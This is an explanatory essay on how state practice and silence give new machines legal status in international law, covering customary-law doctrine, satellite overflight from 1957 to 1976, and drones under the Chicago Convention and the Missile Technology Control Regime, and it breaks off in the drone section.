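# How new machines get their legal status from state practice: drones, cyber operations, autonomous vessels and AI agents

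## How state practice makes law, and what a legal category decides

When a navy lifts another state's underwater drone out of the sea, as China's did with an American one in 2016, the drone's legal category determines what each state can claim. If the drone is a ship in government service, the navy has violated the owner's immunity from seizure. If it is naval equipment, the owner can demand its property back but may not have a ship's right to navigate there. If it is an object adrift, the navy can argue that it was salvaging it.

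International law relies on legal categories like these, each with its own rules. A foreign ship may pass through a country's territorial sea without asking, but a foreign military aircraft needs permission to enter the airspace above it. Whether a machine that skims just over the waves has a right of passage therefore depends on its category. The treaties that use words such as "ship" and "aircraft" mostly date from a time when such machines carried crews, and they rarely settle which category a new kind of machine belongs to. No world legislature can amend them quickly, and international courts hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented.

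State practice consists of what states do and officially say, and sometimes what they let pass without protest. Under certain conditions, this conduct makes new law or settles the meaning of existing law, but often it does neither.

### Custom and its two elements

Customary international law, or custom, is unwritten law that binds states because they generally follow a practice and accept it as law. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states, applies it alongside treaties. The usual guide to identifying custom is a set of 16 conclusions from the International Law Commission (2018), a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. The Commission sent governments a draft in 2016 before adopting the conclusions, which the General Assembly then welcomed. The conclusions are not binding, but they follow the method that states and international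 courts already used.

Under conclusion 2 of the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), anyone who alleges a customary rule must show that a general practice exists and that states accept it as law. This acceptance, called opinio juris, means that states act from a sense of legal right or obligation and not merely from convenience or courtesy. In the commentaries' example, governments roll out a red carpet for visiting heads of state, but none of them believes that the law requires it, so the practice creates no customary rule. A conviction that something ought to be law, with no practice to support it, is only an aspiration and does not create a rule either.

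Almost anything a state does in an official capacity can count as practice. The International Law Commission lists diplomatic correspondence, legislation, administrative acts, court decisions, conduct around treaties and resolutions, and operations on the ground, such as seizing property, moving vessels and deploying certain weapons. Lifting a drone out of the water and sending a diplomatic note to demand its return therefore both count. No form of practice automatically outranks another, but secret conduct does not contribute to customary law until other states learn of it. Companies do not create customary law, however much of a technology they build and operate, though their actions may provoke states into conduct that counts.

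Some practice weighs more than other practice. Statements that officials make casually or in the heat of the moment usually carry less weight than considered ones. This matters during an incident, when a spokesman tends to comment before the government's lawyers do. A practice that disadvantages a state, or runs against its plain interests, is better evidence of opinio juris, because convenience cannot explain it. One organ of a state does not settle the state's position alone. In *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), Italy relied on a Greek supreme court judgment that denied immunity for the acts of foreign armed forces. The ICJ considered the rest of the Greek record, including the government's refusal to enforce that judgment and a contrary ruling by a special supreme court, and found that Greek practice as a whole contradicted Italy's argument.

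A state's inaction can count both as practice and as evidence of opinio juris. It is practice when the state deliberately abstains from doing something. Under conclusion 10(3), a state's failure to react over time to what others do can be evidence of opinio juris if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. According to the International Law Commission, a state is in a position to react if it knows of the practice, or the practice is so widely publicized that it must be assumed to know, and it has enough time and ability to respond. Circumstances may call for a reaction where the practice damages the silent state's interests or rights. Silence that meets these conditions is acquiescence, which a state can prevent by protesting, meaning objecting officially.

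### How much practice, and whose

Lawyers still take the test for when state practice becomes customary law from the ICJ's 1969 judgment in *North Sea Continental Shelf*. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that West Germany had to divide the North Sea bed with them by an equidistance line. West Germany had never ratified the treaty that contained this method, but its neighbours argued that the method had become custom. The Court disagreed. It held that practice must be "both extensive and virtually uniform" and must include the practice of states whose interests the rule specially affects. States must also have acted in a way that shows a general recognition that a legal rule is involved. The Court added that a short period of practice does not in itself prevent a custom from forming. Some time must still pass, and the International Law Commission rejects "instant custom".

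A state can be "specially affected" by a rule without being powerful. For a rule on navigation, the International Law Commission would look at coastal states as well as the states whose flags the ships fly. For a rule on foreign investment, it would look at the countries that receive capital as well as those that export it. During the drafting, one member of the Commission pointed out that small states can be specially affected, as landlocked states are on access to the sea. By the same reasoning, the states specially affected by a new machine would include those that find it in their waters or airspace, and a pattern that only its operators follow is not yet general practice.

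No fixed number of states is necessary. Where occasions to act are rare, a few instances may be enough if other states' inaction also reflects acceptance, though the Federal Court of Australia observed in 2016 that proving a rule gets harder as the instances get fewer. Uniformity is a separate requirement. In *Anglo-Norwegian Fisheries* (1951), Britain argued that international law barred states from drawing a line longer than ten miles across the mouth of a bay. Some states used that limit but others used different ones, so the ICJ held that no general rule had formed. In the *Asylum* case (1950), it found that the way states granted diplomatic asylum fluctuated so much, and was so influenced by political expediency, that it could discern no constant usage.

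The instances must also be comparable. The ICJ's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, said in *Lotus* (1927), a case about a collision at sea, that only precedents offering a close analogy can reveal a general principle. This test is hard to apply to new machines. Whether shooting down a crewed aircraft is a close analogy for shooting down a drone depends in part on whether the drone is an aircraft, which may be the point in dispute.

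A customary rule can survive deviations from it. In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States over US support for armed rebels, the ICJ declined to require that states follow a customary rule perfectly. Courts should generally treat inconsistent conduct as a breach of the rule, not as the start of a new one. If a state defends its conduct by invoking an exception that the rule already contains, it confirms the rule, whether or not the defence is valid. The justification a state gives for an act therefore matters a great deal. If a navy seizes a foreign craft and says the craft endangered shipping, the law on immunity does not change, but if it says that uncrewed craft have no immunity, it is making a new legal claim that other governments can accept or reject.

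If a significant number of states object to an emerging rule, there is no general practice accepted as law and the rule does not form. If the rule does form, a state that has consistently opposed it may still be exempt as a persistent objector. In the classic example, *Anglo-Norwegian Fisheries*, the ICJ said that even if the ten-mile limit had been a general rule, it would not have applied to Norway, which had always opposed attempts to apply it to the Norwegian coast. Under Conclusion 15 of the International Law Commission, the state must object clearly while the rule is still forming, because a later objection does not exempt it. It must also tell other states and keep objecting afterwards when its silence might suggest that it has given up.

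### Three routes to a legal class

A machine can acquire a legal class by three routes, and arguments about drones and ships often run them together.

States can form a new customary rule about the machine. This requires both general practice and opinio juris, the belief that the law requires or permits that practice. The rule binds every state, including those that have joined no relevant treaty, except states that persistently objected while it was forming. Custom is the natural route where no treaty covers the question, as when the first satellites crossed foreign territory.

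States can instead settle what a word in a treaty covers by how they apply the treaty. Under article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in light of the rest of the treaty and its purpose. Under article 31(3)(b), the interpreter must also take account of subsequent practice in applying the treaty, if it "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". According to the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018), these rules are also customary law, so they apply to states that never joined the Vienna Convention.

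Suppose that forty parties to an aviation treaty register drones as aircraft and the other parties do nothing. If their silence amounts to agreement, article 31(3)(b) applies and an interpreter has to take the practice into account. Otherwise, the practice is only a supplementary aid under article 32. An interpreter may then use it to confirm a meaning reached by other means, or to choose a meaning where the text remains ambiguous or leads to an absurd result, but does not have to give it any weight.

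Finally, a single state can classify the machine in a statute, a military manual or a register. That classification governs its own officials. Internationally, it is one item of state practice and does not bind other states until they accept it. In *Anglo-Norwegian Fisheries*, the ICJ said that only the coastal state can draw the baselines from which it measures its territorial sea, but that international law determines whether those lines are valid against other states. Even when two states share a view of what custom requires, the Court said in the Nicaragua case, it must still find practice that supports the rule. A unilateral classification may also constrain the state that made it. Under the doctrine of estoppel, a state before a tribunal cannot go back on an earlier statement of fact if another state relied on it to its detriment or if the state that made it benefited. A government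 that has insisted for years that its drones are aircraft may therefore find it hard to deny that another state's drones are aircraft.

Most disputes about a new machine's legal category are about the meaning of words in a treaty. States disagree about whether a particular machine is a warship or an aircraft, but hardly anyone contests that warships enjoy immunity or that foreign military aircraft need permission to enter national airspace. A state that calls its drone an aircraft is claiming the benefit of an existing rule rather than proposing a new one, so its claim should be assessed under article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs treaty interpretation.

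The evidence also tends to be more useful for interpreting treaties than for proving custom. When governments register a machine or require a permit for it, they are usually applying a treaty, and the International Law Commission does not treat compliance with a treaty obligation as, by itself, evidence of opinio juris. But those acts are the kind of practice that counts under article 31(3)(b). Custom also has no agreed wording to interpret. Scholars disagree about whether one can extend a customary rule to a new technology by reasoning from the rule's purpose, or must check each time whether the practice that created the rule covers the new case.

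The treaty route is no easier than custom. Custom needs broad and representative acceptance with little or no objection, while article 31(3)(b) requires the agreement of all the parties. When a treaty has nearly 200 parties, most of which have never dealt with the machine in question, their agreement nearly always has to be inferred from silence.

### When silence counts as acceptance

The ICJ's best-known judgment on silence, *Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962), concerned a map of the frontier between Cambodia and Siam, now Thailand. In 1904 France, which then ruled Cambodia as a protectorate, agreed with Siam that the frontier would follow the watershed. Siam lacked the technical means to survey it, so the Siamese members of the joint commission asked their French colleagues to have the maps made. One map departed from the watershed and placed the temple in Cambodia. France sent it to the Siamese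 government, which did not object. Half a century later the Court held that Siam had accepted the line on the map. Danae Azaria points out in *State Silence as Acceptance* (2024) that the judges did not expressly consider whether Siam's technical weakness had affected its ability to react.

Arguments from silence have since become routine. According to a count by Azaria, a professor of international law at University College London, about a quarter of the ICJ's decisions in the 1950s considered a state's silence, compared with 89 per cent of those from 2000 to 2009. In her account, silence has no legal meaning by default. Acquiescence is an exception, and it works as a presumption. It lets a judge or government lawyer who can establish only that a state was silent infer acceptance from that silence.

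Azaria argues that silence can be presumed to mean acceptance partly because states readily protest to protect their rights, so a state that says nothing to a clear and repeated claim against its interests has probably accepted it. The Permanent Court reasoned this way in *Lotus*, where it thought it hardly probable that France and Germany would have failed to protest against earlier foreign prosecutions if they had believed them unlawful. The presumption will sometimes be wrong, since a silent state may in fact be opposed. Azaria argues that the law tolerates these errors because it matters more that states can rely on settled positions and that the law can develop without a legislature. She compares this to Jeremy Bentham's defence of the presumption of innocence, in which a judge in doubt prefers wrongly acquitting to wrongly convicting.

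Because the presumption can be false, courts apply it only under certain conditions. The circumstances must call for a reaction, and on her reading of the cases, they do so only when another state consistently makes a definite legal claim that affects the silent state's rights. In *Somalia v. Kenya* (2021), Kenya argued that Somalia had acquiesced in a maritime boundary along a line of latitude. But Kenya's own legislation and its submission to a UN body had contradicted its claim to that boundary, and the ICJ found that Kenya had not maintained the claim consistently enough to require a response from Somalia. A state that acts without offering a legal justification also gives other states no definite claim to accept. Many incidents with new machines will fail to meet the conditions for this reason, since the operator of a machine on a delicate mission often prefers not to explain the mission.

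The silent state must also have been in a position to react. It cannot plead ignorance of something it should have known. In *Anglo-Norwegian Fisheries*, the Court held that Britain, a maritime power with fishing interests off Norway, could not have been unaware of a Norwegian decree of 1869. Azaria thinks it arguable that a state should now also know of a clear legal claim made in a tweet. War can excuse silence, and in the Kenyan case the Court took account of the civil war that had deprived Somalia of a working government from 1991 to 2005. Lack of money or technology has not so far excused silence, though Azaria suggests that it could affect what a government should have known. A country with no drone programme, for example, might well miss the significance of a claim about drones.

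Lastly, a reasonable time must pass, though the cases set no fixed period. Almost thirty years without a protest from Malaysia was enough in a 2008 case over the island of Pedra Branca. In the *Gulf of Maine* case, almost five years of American silence about Canadian exploration permits was too short. Azaria reads the temple judgment as implying that two years can be enough for a claim to territory. *State silence in international law* (Azaria, 2026), the text of her speech to the Council of Europe's legal advisers, says that these factors work together. The clearer, steadier and more widespread the claim, the sooner silence starts to count against those the claim affects.

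Azaria does not dispute that governments keep quiet for reasons that have nothing to do with law. They may want to keep their options open, they may not recognise the government making the claim, or they may fear for a trade deal. Her research project sent government legal advisers an anonymous questionnaire listing eleven possible reasons for silence. Those who answered had, between them, experienced all eleven, though nobody from the Asian and Pacific group replied. Azaria's *Inferring a ‘dispute’ from state silence* argues that courts may also infer opposition from silence, under similar conditions to those for inferring acceptance. During the Commission's work on treaty interpretation, Azaria records, the Czech Republic objected to counting silence as evidence of agreement at all. The United Kingdom asked for wording that required circumstances to call "manifestly" for a reaction, so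 that states would not create practice inadvertently. The final text does not include "manifestly".

International judges have rarely accepted good neighbourliness, domestic politics or economic need as an explanation for a state's silence. Such explanations work better against the looser claims of commentators who treat a week of silence after an incident as worldwide consent. Secrecy alone defeats many of these claims. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why silence isn’t always golden* points out that a state cannot react to espionage it never learned of, and the same problem applies to silence about cyber operations. The use of arguments from silence is also biased. According to Lawfare's *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law*, scholars who treat silence as significant in that field more often do so to support wider claims to use force.

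It is also unclear which states must respond when a claim affects all of them. Hersch Lauterpacht, later a judge of the ICJ, wrote in 1950 of a "duty to protest". Azaria replies that no such duty exists and that the idea ignored how little smaller states could do about the claims of the great maritime powers. The legal advisers who answered her questionnaire disagreed about whether a third state should be expected to react to a new justification for force, and some did not know whether their own state was expected to. Azaria thinks a state should be expected to react only if something more links it to the dispute, such as its place in the region or its participation in a Security Council debate. She also warns that an observer who finds no reaction may have failed to look in the right languages or archives.

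### Five questions to ask of an incident

These rules can be reduced to a short list of questions to ask of a claim about customary law and, with small adjustments, of a claim about what a word in a treaty means.

1. Who asserted a legal category? A state must have made the claim, and made it as a claim of law. A company's description of its product does not count, and a military spokesman's choice of noun counts for little.
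2. Who could react? Look for the states that knew or should have known, whose rights the claim affected, and whose governments were able to respond.
3. Who did react, and in what terms? A protest that a seizure was unlawful preserves the protester's position. Complaints that it was unfriendly or dangerous may leave the legal claim unanswered.
4. How uniform was the conduct? Compare what each state said about its own machines with what it said about other people's, and check whether the states on the receiving end followed the same pattern as the operators.
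5. How long did it last? One incident can start a practice, but silence needs a reasonable time before anyone can read it as acceptance, and a later protest may still arrive within that time.

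## Satellites, 1957 to 1976: how passage overhead came to be accepted

Lawyers usually cite satellites when they want an example of states' silence making law quickly. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, no treaty gave one state's spacecraft a right to pass above another state. Ten years later both superpowers had signed a treaty that made outer space free for all states to use, and hardly anyone had objected to satellites passing overhead in the meantime. But American planners had been working since 1955 to prevent such objections, and it took a series of UN votes to turn the lack of objection into a rule.

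### Airspace without a ceiling

In article 1 of the Paris Convention (1919), the parties recognised that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty over the air space above its territory". The Chicago Convention (1944), which still governs civil aviation, repeats the rule almost word for word. Neither treaty sets a height at which sovereignty ends. The rule can be read to mean that a state's territory rises without limit, so that a satellite needs permission from every country it passes over, or that "air space" is only the part of the sky that contains air, so that a satellite flies above it.

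*Artificial Satellites*, a 1957 note in the American Journal of International Law, argued that nobody could expect the existing air agreements to deal with spacecraft. It relied on the jurist Wilfred Jenks, who thought that basic astronomical facts ruled out sovereignty in outer space. Because the Earth spins and moves around the Sun, a column of French territory extending into space would pass through a different part of the universe every second. The note argued that the closest analogy was the high seas, where any ship may sail.

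### The American plan

The United States wanted satellites so that it could photograph the Soviet Union. In 1950 the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, warned that Soviet leaders would treat the loss of secrecy as a serious violation of sovereignty. As Gallagher and Steinbruner recount in *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, RAND's analysts also expected that the satellites would not stay secret for long. They thought preparing a favourable political setting mattered as much as building the satellites.

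President Eisenhower's advisers found that setting in the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme planned for July 1957 to December 1958. *NSC 5520* (1955), a secret National Security Council policy paper, proposed launching a scientific satellite of 5 to 10 pounds, which would also test the principle of "Freedom of Space". It did so on condition that the United States do nothing to imply that it needed prior consent from the countries below, which would have conceded that they could refuse.

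Hall's *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy* (1992) calls the scientific programme a stalking horse for the military one. Hall records that in 1956 the administration stopped officials from discussing space flight in public, to avoid an international debate about the principle of free passage. Historians still disagree about how much the wish for a precedent influenced the choice of a scientific satellite. But according to Terrill, an Air Force colonel who studied the policy, the administration cared little about being first into space as long as other states accepted free passage.

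The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957. It crossed international boundaries and, according to NASA, drew no diplomatic protests. Four days after the launch, Donald Quarles, a senior defence official, summed up a discussion with Eisenhower and said that the Russians had unintentionally helped the United States by establishing the freedom of international space. Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite. The United States launched its own first satellite in January 1958, also without asking other countries for permission.

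### From silence to a treaty

States' silence in 1957 proves less on its own than lawyers often claim. Azaria argues that silence counts as acceptance only when another state has made a definite legal claim. The Soviet Union had launched its satellite without making one, and the United States was deliberately avoiding the question. Other governments had also been introduced to satellites as a scientific project, which the White House announced in July 1955. They may have been content to let a research satellite pass without having any view on other kinds.

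The legal claim came later, at the UN. By 1959 an ad hoc General Assembly committee had accepted that states could fly space vehicles over any territory, but, as Hall notes, only for peaceful uses. The Soviet Union, one of the two countries with satellites, took no part. According to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, it and its allies boycotted the committee because they thought it was weighted towards the West, and India and the United Arab Republic joined the boycott. In December 1959 the Assembly replaced the committee with a permanent one that had more members from the Soviet bloc.

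On 20 December 1961 the Assembly adopted resolution 1721, which commended to states the principles that outer space is free for all of them to explore and use and that none may appropriate it. The Institute of International Law (1963), a private body of scholars, noted that the vote was unanimous, endorsed the same principles and called for a treaty or declaration. The Assembly adopted its own Declaration of Legal Principles, again unanimously, on 13 December 1963. States then put the two principles into articles I and II of the Outer Space Treaty (1967). The treaty has no separate clause on flying over other countries, but the right to do so follows from the freedom to use space.

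Manfred Lachs, a Polish judge who had chaired the UN subcommittee that negotiated these texts, gave the best-known account in his 1969 dissent in *North Sea Continental Shelf*. He wrote that the launching states sought no permission, the other states did not protest, and freedom of movement in space became law within a remarkably short time. Lee and Freeland (2003) quote the passage in *The Crystallisation of General Assembly Space Declarations into Customary International Law*. Lachs's account is accurate, but it omits the votes in which states explained what their silence had meant.

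The same conduct could also count as practice on the meaning of "airspace" in the Chicago Convention. But an interpretation of the convention could not have bound the Soviet Union before it joined in 1970.

### Cheng's "instant" custom

Bin Cheng, who taught air and space law in London, asked whether the Assembly's votes could have made law by themselves. His article in the Indian Journal of International Law (1965) had the title *United Nations Resolutions on Outer Space: "Instant" International Customary Law?*

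Mejía-Lemos (2015), in *Some considerations regarding "'Instant' International Customary Law", fifty years later*, reconstructs Cheng's argument. Cheng accepted the orthodox view that General Assembly resolutions do not bind member states. But he thought that custom had only one essential element, opinio juris, because in a system with no legislature a rule binds states when they recognise it as binding. Practice only helped to prove that recognition. On this view, no period of time was necessary. States could accept a rule as law on the day of a vote, and the resolution could be the evidence that they had.

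Cheng did not think the space resolutions had achieved this. He regarded them as non-binding standards and wrote that the ban on appropriating celestial bodies might become custom "in time" if UN members, including both superpowers, upheld it. He later complained that critics had overlooked the question mark in his title, and one French reviewer described the article as often cited and rarely read.

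Robert Jennings, a former judge of the ICJ, called instant custom a contradiction in terms. Cheng answered that lawyers happily use oxymorons such as "maritime territory". Other objections concern the idea itself. At the founding conference of the UN in 1945, the Philippines proposed giving the Assembly power to legislate, and no other state voted for it. Maurice Mendelson, a British international lawyer, objected to counting a resolution twice, as both practice and proof that states accept the practice as law. Robert Kolb, a Swiss scholar, observed that the less time a supposed custom needs, the more it resembles an agreement. Mejía-Lemos concludes that the way states and courts identify custom does not support Cheng's claim that it has a single element.

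The right to pass overhead does not depend on Cheng's theory. By the 1963 declaration, two states had been flying satellites over the rest of the world for six years without protest over passage itself, which counts as practice under any definition. The theory would matter more for parts of the declaration on which states had almost no practice in 1963, such as the duty to return astronauts who land abroad. Satellites are therefore good evidence that custom can form quickly, but not that it can form without practice.

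### The Soviet objection to spy satellites

The United States was already photographing the Soviet Union from U-2 aircraft. They flew above 70,000 feet, higher than any known fighter could reach, but this was still Soviet airspace, so the flights plainly violated Soviet sovereignty. Soviet forces shot one down on 1 May 1960, and Moscow protested. That August an American satellite returned its first film of Soviet territory. It served the same purpose as the U-2, but Moscow could not base a complaint on airspace without condemning Sputnik as well.

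The Soviet Union instead objected to the purpose of the flights. In 1962 it proposed a UN declaration under which collecting intelligence by satellite would be incompatible with humanity's aims in space. The National Security Council (1962) settled the American response that July. The United States would maintain that space was as free as the high seas, publicly defend the principle of observation, and reject any definition of "peaceful uses" that excluded it. Officials were to avoid the word "reconnaissance" and speak of "observation" or "photographic" satellites. The Council suggested studying whether to call some weather satellites "photographic" now and then, so that the public would get used to the idea. Officials were also to avoid publicity about anti-satellite weapons, since it might suggest that attacking a satellite could be justified.

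This attention to vocabulary went back to at least 1958, when, according to Hall, the head of the Pentagon's research agency told the Air Force to stop calling its satellite programme a "weapon system", partly to limit any diplomatic protest.

The Soviet Union launched its own photographic satellites from 1962 and dropped its objection to spying from orbit the following year. The 1963 declaration has no clause on reconnaissance. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", a phrase diplomats used to refer to spy satellites without naming them. The evidence that spying from orbit is lawful is still thinner than the evidence for passage overhead, because it consists largely of a withdrawn Soviet objection and a treaty between two countries. For years the United States also would not officially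 acknowledge its programme, so other states had no open claim to respond to.

### The missing boundary

States agreed on all this without deciding where airspace ends and outer space begins. The United Nations record of a debate in the Assembly's First Committee shows that one delegate argued that outer space was open to everyone and that no state could own it. He was content to leave its lower limit to a future agreement, which would also have to take account of national security. The United Nations' *Report of the Legal Subcommittee on the work of its forty-second session* (2003) shows that diplomats were still considering the question decades later.

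The U-2 flew at a little over 20 kilometres, while a satellite much below 150 kilometres soon falls out of orbit. Any plausible boundary between airspace and outer space lay between those heights, where hardly anything stayed for long, so states could agree that satellites were above it without saying where it was.

### Why passage was easy to accept

Satellites had advantages that later machines have rarely had, including publicity. Moscow announced Sputnik's flight, radio amateurs picked up its signal and people went outside to look for it, so no government could say it had not known about the flight.

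The only two states with satellites were rivals, and both benefited from the rule allowing passage overhead. The Soviet Union had already flown satellites over other countries, and the United States wanted to do the same with cameras. If only one of them had been able to reach orbit, the other would have had good reason to protest, as Moscow did about the U-2.

Countries gave up very little by letting satellites pass overhead. A small satellite damaged nothing and took up no space they were using. NSC 5520 pointed out that it could not drop a bomb on them, because anything released from it would continue alongside it in orbit.

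None of those countries could have stopped it, so their silence is somewhat weaker evidence that they accepted it, though a protest would have required only a diplomatic note. Some could not have sent even a note, because much of Africa was still under colonial rule in 1957. Kenya did not join the UN until three days after the vote on the 1963 declaration.

### The equatorial states' claim

A permanent position in orbit is more valuable to the country below than a moment's passage. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and so appears fixed in the sky, which is ideal for communications. Satellites placed too close together in this orbit interfere with each other's signals. In December 1976 a group of countries on the equator met in Bogotá and claimed the parts of the orbit above their territory. The *Declaration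 of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976) lists Brazil, Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire as signatories, although *The Bogotá Declaration and the Curious Case of Geostationary Orbit*, from the Denver Journal of International Law and Policy, describes Brazil as an observer.

They argued that the orbit exists because of the Earth's gravity, so it is a natural resource of the countries beneath it and not part of outer space. Since states had never defined outer space, they said, the treaty's ban on appropriation could not apply to the orbit. Anyone who wanted to keep a satellite over their territory would need their permission, and satellites already there had acquired no rights. They did not object to other satellites passing overhead.

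At a conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates satellite positions and radio frequencies, the equatorial states recorded that they were not bound by decisions about their segments. According to the Space Studies Institute, states with space programmes and other parties to the 1967 treaty "vigorously rejected" the claim. ITU conferences had to debate it in the 1980s, but it "was not taken seriously", according to Oberst's *Equitable Access To Space* (2002).

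The claim had several weaknesses. Other states had been using the orbit since 1964 without asking, and a late objection does not exempt a state from a customary rule. Some of the claimants had ratified the treaty, which bans appropriation by any means. Their argument from gravity would apply to every orbit, including the Moon's. They also accepted free passage at lower altitudes, so they were claiming a strip of territory 35,800 kilometres up without sovereignty over most of the space between it and the ground. And they could not enforce a permit system, so state practice continued to contradict their claim.

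Their complaint about how the law had been made was stronger. They said the treaty's terms were written when developing countries lacked the scientific advice to see what the industrialised powers were proposing. Courts have not so far accepted lack of technology as an excuse for a state's silence, but these states could hardly have judged in the 1960s what a place in orbit would be worth.

The equatorial states had more success when they asked for a share of the orbit than when they claimed sovereignty over it. In 1988 the ITU adopted a plan that reserved at least one orbital position for each member country, and in 2002 Colombia put forward proposals for "equitable access". Colombia's 1991 constitution still lists a segment of the geostationary orbit as part of the country, but satellite operators do not ask Colombia for permission to use it.

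## Drones, 1919 to 2026: aircraft in air law, missiles in export control

A 1929 treaty amendment required permission before a pilotless aircraft flew over another country, long before most countries owned drones. By contrast, states had to work out from scratch whether satellites could pass overhead. In 1987 seven governments put large drones on the same export control list as ballistic missiles, because either might deliver a nuclear weapon.

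A large military drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper has therefore had two legal categories at once. Governments must treat it as an aircraft when they fly it across a border, but for most of the period since 1987 they have had to treat it much like a missile when they export it. Both can apply because air law governs who may enter whose airspace, while export control is about what a buyer could do with the machine. Since 2017 the United States has been trying to take drones out of the missile category, first by trying to persuade other governments and then by acting alone.

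### Pilotless aircraft in the treaties

The Paris Convention of 1919 divided aircraft into private and state aircraft and had no provision on pilotless aircraft. As Fiallos Pazmino recounts in *Legal perspectives on the cross-border operations of unmanned aircraft systems* (2019), the parties added one in a protocol of 1929, which came into force in 1933. Under it, an aircraft "capable of being flown without a pilot" needed special authorisation to fly without one over another party's territory.

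At the Chicago conference of 1944, the Indian delegation proposed almost the same words, and they became article 8 of the Chicago Convention. The article also requires each state to control pilotless flights in regions open to civil aircraft so that they do not endanger those aircraft.

Article 8 of the Chicago Convention uses the phrase "flown without a pilot", which the Convention does not define. The phrase could cover any aircraft with nobody on board, or only an aircraft that nobody is flying, even remotely. Under the second reading, a drone that someone steers from a ground station has a pilot and falls outside article 8. The choice matters because the Convention places fewer restrictions on ordinary civil aircraft. Under article 5, those not running a scheduled service may generally enter another party's airspace without asking first.

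The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that the Chicago Convention created, chose the broad meaning. In 2003 one of its technical conferences endorsed a document that described an unmanned aerial vehicle as a pilotless aircraft in the sense of article 8, whether someone controls it remotely or it flies a programmed course by itself. The ICAO Assembly, where every member state has a seat, approved this understanding in 2004. In March 2011 ICAO published Circular 328, which advised governments that all unmanned aircraft therefore come under article 8.

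In March 2012 ICAO adopted its first standards on drones, in the convention's annexes on the rules of the air and on registration marks. Under these standards, an aircraft meant to operate with no pilot on board is "unmanned", and one that a person flies from a remote station is a "remotely piloted aircraft". The second kind is also "pilotless" under article 8 of the convention, which Fiallos Pazmino concedes may sound like a contradiction. Standards carry more weight than a circular because a state that cannot comply with a standard must notify ICAO.

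Under the treaty, an aircraft without a pilot is still an aircraft, but it needs special permission to cross a border. ICAO interpreted this rule to include aircraft with a remote pilot. State practice was much more limited. In August 2016 ICAO asked its members whether, in the previous two years, foreign operators had requested permission under article 8 to fly civil drones. Only 61 states replied. Of these, 26 had received requests, and they approved 80 per cent of the requests.

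Those replies fit the broad reading. The requests came from operators, many of them presumably companies, whose conduct is not state practice, but the governments that granted or refused the requests were applying article 8. Still, about two-thirds of ICAO's members did not answer, and the survey could not count drones flown across a border without a request. The evidence that the parties agree comes more from the Assembly's approval and the absence of any obvious reason to object, since the broad reading gives every state control over other people's drones in its own airspace.

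### Civil and state aircraft

A military drone such as a Reaper needs permission to fly over another state, just as a civil survey drone does, but under a different rule. Under article 3, the Chicago Convention applies to civil aircraft and not to state aircraft, which include those used in military, customs and police services. ICAO's standards for remotely piloted aircraft therefore do not bind an air force. However, article 3(c) forbids state aircraft to fly over another state without authorisation.

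The split matters more once the drone is in the air. A civil drone must meet international rules on registration and airworthiness. In regulating its military aircraft, a state need only have "due regard" for the safety of civil ones. Civil aircraft also have more protection against force. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the parties added article 3 *bis*, under which states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Fiallos Pazmino reads this as covering civil drones, because they are aircraft. The article gives military drones no comparable protection, and states have shot down many of them.

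An aircraft's use determines whether it is a civil or a state aircraft, so a small quadcopter is civil when a farmer inspects crops with it and state when the police fly it over a crowd. Markings and a uniformed pilot usually show which class a crewed plane belongs to, but a cheap drone that drifts over a border may have neither.

### How drones came to share a list with missiles

In April 1987 the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It grew out of talks that the first five held in 1983. The regime now has 35 partners, including Russia and India. China is not a partner but agreed in 1992 to follow the MTCR guidelines.

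*Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the MTCR as an "informal, non-treaty association". Partners make a political promise to follow common guidelines and carry it out through their own export laws. A partner that ignores the guidelines breaks that promise but does not breach international law by doing so.

The guidelines have two categories. Category I consists of complete rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with their main subsystems and the factories that make them. It includes ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and space launchers, but also target and reconnaissance drones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), partners should apply "a strong presumption to deny" Category I exports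 whatever their purpose, and approve them only on "rare occasions". They may not export the factories at all. Category II covers less sensitive items, including complete drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres but carry less than 500 kilograms, and partners have more freedom to export these items.

The regime does not cover crewed aircraft. An F-16 fighter can carry far more than 500 kilograms much farther than 300 kilometres, but the presumption does not apply to it because it has a pilot on board. In 1987 this exception caused little trouble for drones, since hardly anyone was trying to buy a large one. The regime's main target was the Soviet Scud. In *MTCR Reform* (2025), a discussion published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Tom Karako, who directs the centre's missile defence research, describes the Scud as the only widely proliferated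 ballistic missile that then met the criteria.

### The 2020 reinterpretation

The United States circulated a paper on drone exports at the MTCR's 2017 plenary and in March 2018 made a formal proposal that would have let partners treat drones below a certain maximum speed, but not cruise missiles, as Category II. Christopher Ford, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, gives the official account in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020). He puts the threshold at 800 kilometres per hour and says American diplomats took the proposal to five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries, revising it as they went. The MTCR works by consensus, and some partners held out. Ford did not name them, but he complained that even one "bellicose geopolitical revisionist" could block a reform, an apparent reference to Russia.

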